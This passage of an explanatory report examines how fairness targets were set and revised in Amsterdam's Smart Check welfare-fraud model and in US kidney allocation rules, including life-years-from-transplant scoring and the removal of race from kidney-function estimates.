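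Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least as large as that one would appear about one time in thirty. The result was a reason for concern, but not firm proof on its own that the model was biased against women.

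The city's account is less critical than the reporters'. The final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters' evidence is more detailed, since they obtained and published the counts for each group before and after reweighting. But city staff ran the calculations for them, for privacy reasons, and could not fully reproduce some of the city's own earlier results. Both accounts are weak on how the model compared with caseworkers because, according to Lighthouse Reports, it fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

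### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates this to autumn 2024, a year too late.) The council agreed on 17 April 2024, after a technical briefing. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

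Groot Wassink's condition was that the city could rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. More data would have helped them separate bias from chance, but no sample could have provided certainty.

The city's own account says that citizen participation played a crucial role, and that councillors shared the Participation Council's concerns. Both did feed into the process, but the account overstates their effect on the outcome. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before it did, mainly because it thought the project disproportionate. The city went ahead, and stopped only when the model did badly on a test that officials had set. If the pilot had shown equal shares, Smart Check might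 well still be running, even though the Participation Council's objection would have been just as strong.

The officials who regretted the decision had evidence that caseworkers were biased too. While developing the model, the city had measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organizations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others. Smart Check erred in the same directions during the pilot. "It is a decision to go back to the analog process," said Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, and that process has biases of its own. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

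One possible answer is that a model applies the same mistake to every applicant and may make it harder to contest. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". Van der Vliet said the Council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, the constant demand for documents and its distrust of claimants, none of which required choosing between a biased model and biased caseworkers.

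### Where the target could have changed

The city changed the model's inputs and training data but kept equal false positive share as its fairness measure throughout, although it had at least five occasions to reconsider.

| When | What the city had learned | How it could have revised the target |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | The Participation Council found the checks out of proportion | Add a ceiling on needless investigations in every group |
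| May 2022 | The first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants | Compare only people whose applications were in order |
| During reweighting | Correcting for nationality might harm people in other groups | Add parents, and combinations such as migrant women |
| Before the pilot | Caseworkers were biased too, in the opposite direction to the first model | Require the model to beat caseworkers on the same applications |
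| November 2023 | The pilot could not rule out discrimination | State how large a gap is acceptable, and apply the same measure to caseworkers |

Not all of these would have been improvements. Equal false positive rates would have protected careful non-Dutch applicants better, but measuring those rates would have required the city to burden a sample of unflagged applicants with investigations. A ceiling would have addressed part of the Council's complaint about proportion, but not its objection to the use of personal data.

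Adding parents has the strongest case of the first four because it would have taken little work. The city had already used parenthood as a risk factor in its Fraud Scorecard, and the national scandal was about parents. The reporters found the gap by asking the city to run the same comparison for one more characteristic.

On the final occasion, which matters most, the city could have dropped the model but kept the target, because a false positive share can be calculated for any process that flags people. It would then have had to decide how large a gap between men and women to tolerate from its caseworkers, and what to do if they exceeded it. Instead, it held the model to a standard of certainty and returned to a process it already knew did not meet that standard.

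Elected councillors had little chance to raise any of this in time. They learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. In her view, questions such as what counts as bias are political and do not belong in a checklist.

### Since the cancellation

The city did make some plans to examine its caseworkers. In a 2024 letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that nobody can prevent bias entirely, because everyone has some. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those officials make when something looks suspicious. This is a good design because random checks show how common errors are among people nobody suspected. The city can then see whether officials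 suspect one group more often than its error rate would justify.

The same letter shows that the city could learn little from complaints. Between 2021 and 2023 it received 301 complaints about how welfare staff treated people, but it did not sort them by type. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the recorded subject. The city planned to track how many residents felt that staff had treated them properly, but acknowledged that this would not reveal experiences of discrimination. By June 2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

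By then, Bodaar opposed using AI to assess welfare applicants. "We're not going to do that anymore," he said. The register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic. That was the city's finding before the pilot and does not reflect the pilot's results. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

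Van Trigt (2026) reports in a Dutch public administration magazine that in June 2026 the human rights organization Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for public bodies to stop using them before a ban takes effect. A ban would address the objections of people who do not want to be scored at all. It would not help the women whom caseworkers in Amsterdam wrongly flag, because the city has already stopped using its welfare algorithm. De Zwart has suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied.

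## United States kidney allocation, where patients' objections changed the rule

Amsterdam kept its fairness measure throughout and dropped the model. In the United States, patients and doctors have changed the formula that ranks people for a kidney from a dead donor, and later the calculation that determines when some of them can start waiting. The formula ranks individuals rather than comparing groups, so it is not a parity measure. But whoever writes it faces the same problem, because ranking patients requires some view of who ought to get the kidneys.

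The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which Congress provided for in 1984, sets the formula for allocating kidneys. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit, was running the network under a federal contract when the dispute began. In July 2012, 92,696 people were on the waiting list, and only about 11,000 a year got a kidney from a dead donor. The main account of the dispute is Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022), which draws on interviews and unpublished archives. The network's own papers support most of it but differ from it on why one draft failed.

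### Years of life as the goal

Until 2014, a patient's priority depended mainly on time spent on the waiting list. John Friedewald, who chaired the network's kidney committee, disputed the fairness of such a queue in The Hospitalist, saying, "The first come aren't the first served." Some patients die before their turn. The queue also didn't account for how long each kidney was likely to work or each patient to live. Kidneys that could have worked for decades often went to people with only a few years to live, while some young patients had to rejoin the queue because their transplanted kidneys soon failed.

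The committee proposed to count life years from transplant, or LYFT, which it explained in OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008). LYFT is the time a patient can expect to live with a transplant minus the time they can expect to live on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood. Patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis, so each year on it counts as 0.8 of a year. Here is the calculation for two invented patients whose new kidneys would last for the rest of their lives:

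| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected years with a transplant | 20 | 10 |
| Expected years on dialysis without one | 10 | 5 |
| Life years from transplant | 20 − 8 = 12 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Years already spent waiting on dialysis | 1 | 6 |

A queue gives the next kidney to the 60-year-old. Ranking by LYFT gives it to the 30-year-old, and the kidney after that to the next young patient who joins the list. Each of these choices adds six years to the total, but the 60-year-old may never get a transplant.

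### Dallas and the drafts that followed

In February 2007, hundreds of people, including patients, living donors and surgeons, met at an airport hotel in Dallas to discuss ranking patients by LYFT. Robinson described the meeting in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published as *Voices in the Code*. Analysts from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which studies the system but does not run it, presented a forecast that people in their twenties would get 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, and that the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

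Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer from Los Angeles, objected to the plan. He had polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition that slowly destroys the kidneys, and had put off kidney failure for decades with careful medical care and marathon running. Under the plan, he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if he had fallen ill sooner. A defender of the plan could answer that a 25-year-old whose kidneys fail has, through no fault of their own, lived less than half as long as Grawe. Both arguments are about fairness, and adding up life years does not settle which is stronger.

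Patients at the forum also wanted their priority to rise the longer they spent on dialysis. Some people warned the committee that patients with low scores might otherwise lose hope and stop treatment. The committee went through four main versions:

| Year | Who would come first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Patients with the most life years to gain | Far fewer transplants for older people |
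| 2008 | A mix of life years gained and time on dialysis | Too complicated, and no agreement on LYFT |
| 2011 | For the best 20% of kidneys, the patients likely to live longest; for the rest, patients within 15 years of the donor's age | Possible age discrimination |
| 2012 | For the best 20%, the patients likely to live longest; for the rest, mainly those who have waited longest | Older patients still objected |

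In the 2008 version, a patient's score was

0.8 × (1 − q) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × q) × years on dialysis

where q runs from 0 for the best kidneys to 1 for the worst. (Patients whose antibodies rule out many donors got up to four extra points.) If the two patients above would gain the same number of years from any kidney, the 30-year-old scores 9.8 for the best kidney and 1 for the worst, and the 60-year-old scores 6 for both. The younger patient would therefore come first for the best 43% of kidneys. In the committee's simulation, the share of transplants going to people aged 18 to 34 rose from 12.9% to 21.6%, and the share for those aged 50 to 64 fell from 37.8% to 29.5%.

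Robinson told the panel that maximising life years would have favoured wealthier and whiter patients, since they tend to be healthier when their kidneys fail. That may be true of the 2007 version, but the committee forecast that the 2008 version would raise Black patients' share of transplants from 32.5% to 37.7%, and chose it partly for that reason. The 2008 version also counted time on dialysis, so the forecast does not show what effect LYFT alone would have had.

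Transplant surgeons had doubts too. In *Moving kidney allocation forward*, Freeman, Matas and colleagues saw some advantages in the 2008 version but found no clear agreement on using LYFT. The committee then turned to matching donors and patients by age. An MDedge editorial, *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal*, called age matching much better than LYFT but complained that it still moved transplants from older patients to younger ones. In August 2011 the committee received advice that age matching might break the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The committee dropped the idea after consulting lawyers.

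Robinson says the network rejected LYFT partly because of objections like Grawe's. In OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), the committee instead said that LYFT was too complex and that a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next. The 2008 paper largely supports Robinson, because in it the committee wrote that ranking mainly by LYFT gave older people too few transplants, and that it had added time on dialysis after patients asked for it. Patients therefore changed the rule most clearly between 2007 and 2008. Complexity did more than patients' objections to end the 2008 version, and age matching ended for legal reasons.

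### The compromise

Under the 2012 proposal, the 20% of adults with the longest expected survival get priority over other adults for most of the best 20% of kidneys. The survival estimate uses only age, diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. It correctly predicts which of two patients will live longer about 69% of the time. The committee thought this was accurate enough to divide patients into two broad groups, but not to rank them individually.

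Other parts of the rule help patients who are hard to match. Some have antibodies against nearly every donor's tissue and had been getting about one compatible offer every eleven years, compared with 17 a year for patients without such antibodies. The new rule gives the hardest-to-match patients 202 points, equal to 202 years of waiting, and offers them suitable kidneys from anywhere in the country.

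The committee advertised a gain of 8,380 life years from each year's kidneys. This figure is based on how long recipients live after the operation, and younger recipients would have lived longer even without a transplant. The same simulation estimates how many years a transplant adds compared with staying on the waiting list. Multiplying that estimate by the number of transplants, as the committee did for the larger figure, gives a gain of about 2,100 years.

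The proposal drew 225 responses through the network's website, 121 for and 96 against. According to OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013), 43 of the opponents were worried about older patients and 29 about people with polycystic kidney disease. The committee replied that patients over 50, who made up 63% of the list, would get 52% of transplants, compared with 10% under the option that saved the most life years. To keep their share that high, the committee had given up about three quarters of the life years it could have gained, which it called a fair compromise.

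It did not change the survival estimate for people with Grawe's disease, although the LYFT formula had taken that diagnosis into account. A 50-year-old without diabetes, dialysis or an earlier transplant would just get into the top fifth, but the oldest person in it was 54. The board approved the rule in June 2013, and it took effect on December 4, 2014. (Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) wrongly describes the final rule as matching the oldest kidneys to patients by age.)

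### Starting the clock at dialysis

The 2014 rule also changed how the network counts waiting time. Before, an adult's waiting time began when they joined the list, which favoured people whose doctors referred them early. Now it also includes any time on dialysis before that. Under the old rule, a woman who started dialysis in 2010 and joined the list in 2014 would be two years behind a man who did both in 2012. The new rule puts her two years ahead of him.

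Two of the network's eleven regions opposed the change, and one of them feared that dialysis clinics would delay referrals if patients lost nothing by waiting. Some committee members also thought it unfair that patients who had sought a transplant early would be overtaken by others who had not. Other members answered that people can have good reasons for delay, and that the rule should not reward motivation.

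Early results matched the direction of the forecasts. Allan Massie and colleagues reported in 2016 that, in the first nine months, the transplant rate rose by about 19% for Black candidates and 47% for candidates aged 18 to 40, and fell for those over 50. In 2017 Taylor Melanson and colleagues found that the gap in monthly transplant rates between Black and white candidates had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. Part of the early rise was temporary, because people who had spent years on dialysis moved up the list all at once. These studies cover only people on the list, so they do not measure whether Black patients were as likely as white patients to get onto it.

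### The race adjustment

Under the 2014 rule, as before, patients on the list who do not yet need dialysis begin to gain waiting time when their kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute or less. Laboratories usually estimate kidney function from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years they also adjusted the estimate for race, because studies had found higher average creatinine in people who identified as Black. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive (2026) that laboratory reports typically gave one value for Black patients and another for everyone else.

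The adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by about 16–18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*. With a 16% increase, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 19 had a recorded value of 22 and could not start accruing waiting time until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17. Someone losing two points a year would therefore start about 17 months later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

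The campaign against the adjustment began mostly with medical students and doctors. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, dropped it in 2017. Two years later, the kidney specialist Nwamaka Eneanya and two colleagues argued in a medical journal that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. Defenders of the adjustment worried that lower estimates would lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in healthy Black people or withhold drugs that are unsafe for people with weak kidneys.

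In 2021 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, found that it typically underestimates Black patients' kidney function by 3.6 points and overestimates other patients' by 3.9. The old equation typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points for Black patients and 0.5 for others. Both equations make errors that differ by group, but for access to a transplant, the old errors were worse for Black patients because they delayed treatment. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between groups.

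The network's index of kidney quality also adjusted for race, treating a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail, other things being equal. The network removed race from the index in October 2024.

### Giving the time back

The network banned race-based estimates in its rules from July 27, 2022. The ban protected future patients, but people already waiting kept their late starting dates. Healio's *Black patients impacted by eGFR race coefficient can modify transplant waitlist time* (2023) reports that the board voted unanimously on December 5, 2022, to restore the lost time. OPTN's *Modify waiting time for candidates affected by race-inclusive estimated glomerular filtration rate*, an earlier draft, made participation optional for hospitals. The final rule, in force since January 5, 2023, made it compulsory.

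Each transplant programme had to identify its Black candidates, look for old test results and apply to correct their waiting times. It also had to write to all its kidney candidates before and after the review, so patients did not have to discover the error themselves. For example, if a patient's March 2019 result was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or less without it, their waiting time now starts in March 2019.

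By June 2025, more than 21,000 candidates had been credited with additional waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 181,314 candidates by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues. The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, but described the increase as short-term. Transplant rates are now declining, according to ConsultantLive's headline. Some decline is to be expected, since restored time can move each person up the list only once.

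The remedy did not add any kidneys, so moving some patients up the list moved others down. Those others had done nothing wrong, but some had been ahead only because of the error. A greater weakness is that the remedy requires an old test result. Someone who first saw a kidney specialist when dialysis was already urgent may not have one. The remedy also does nothing for patients who died waiting.

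Both revisions are still unfinished. In 2025 the network updated the continuing duties of transplant programmes, which must assess every candidate for lost time and report the outcome to the candidate within ten business days. McGovern (2026) notes in *From Equation to Equity* that, outside the network's rules, health systems have adopted the race-free equation unevenly, so some patients may still be referred late. The network has also been planning to replace the 2014 rule's separate categories with a single composite score. The age question will matter even more under that score, because the share of candidates aged 55 or over rose from 33% in 1999 to 55% in 2021, according to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*.

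### What made revision possible, and what it cost

Federal rules require the network to review its allocation policies periodically and revise them as appropriate, so a permanent committee was in place to receive Grawe's objection in 2007 and the complaints about race more than a decade later. The committee published its drafts with reasons, much as accountability for reasonableness requires, and the network's board had the power to change the rule.

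The committee could also predict who would lose under each option before choosing one. It reviewed more than 50 simulations, and three of the local organizations that collect donated organs had joined a voluntary trial, begun in 2006, that counted waiting time from the start of dialysis. Because the network collects data on every candidate and transplant, researchers could check the results afterwards. For the race-free estimates, the measures OPTN (2024) lists for monitoring include deaths on the waiting list and the share of Black candidates who join before dialysis. A city or lender copying this process would have to pay for analysts and plain-language explanations as well as meetings.

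The new rule took effect eleven years after the board ordered its review in 2003. If the forecast of 2,100 extra life years was right, patients lost about that many for each year of delay. Some of the time went into making the rule fairer to older people, but more than two years passed between the proposal's publication and the rule taking effect.

Robinson found that the long debate and its documents also largely left out geography. Organs went first to patients in local zones with arbitrary borders, and waiting times could differ twentyfold between zones, according to Stanford HAI. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the zones, which forced a change to lung allocation within days. The network later accepted that it could not justify the zones for kidneys either, and replaced them in 2021.

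Patients also did not have an equal chance to take part. They had to find the time and money to attend, and Robinson told the panel, according to Hendrix's transcript, that the transplant world did not set a good example in helping them. People with polycystic kidney disease had a foundation to speak for them, but patients whom no doctor had referred for a transplant had no similar group. The committee's 2008 paper reported that 341,000 Americans had end-stage kidney disease in 2005, but only 76,502 people were registered for a kidney in 2008. Many of the others were too ill for surgery, but some could have had a transplant if a doctor had referred them. A fairer ranking of the people on the list did not help those patients.
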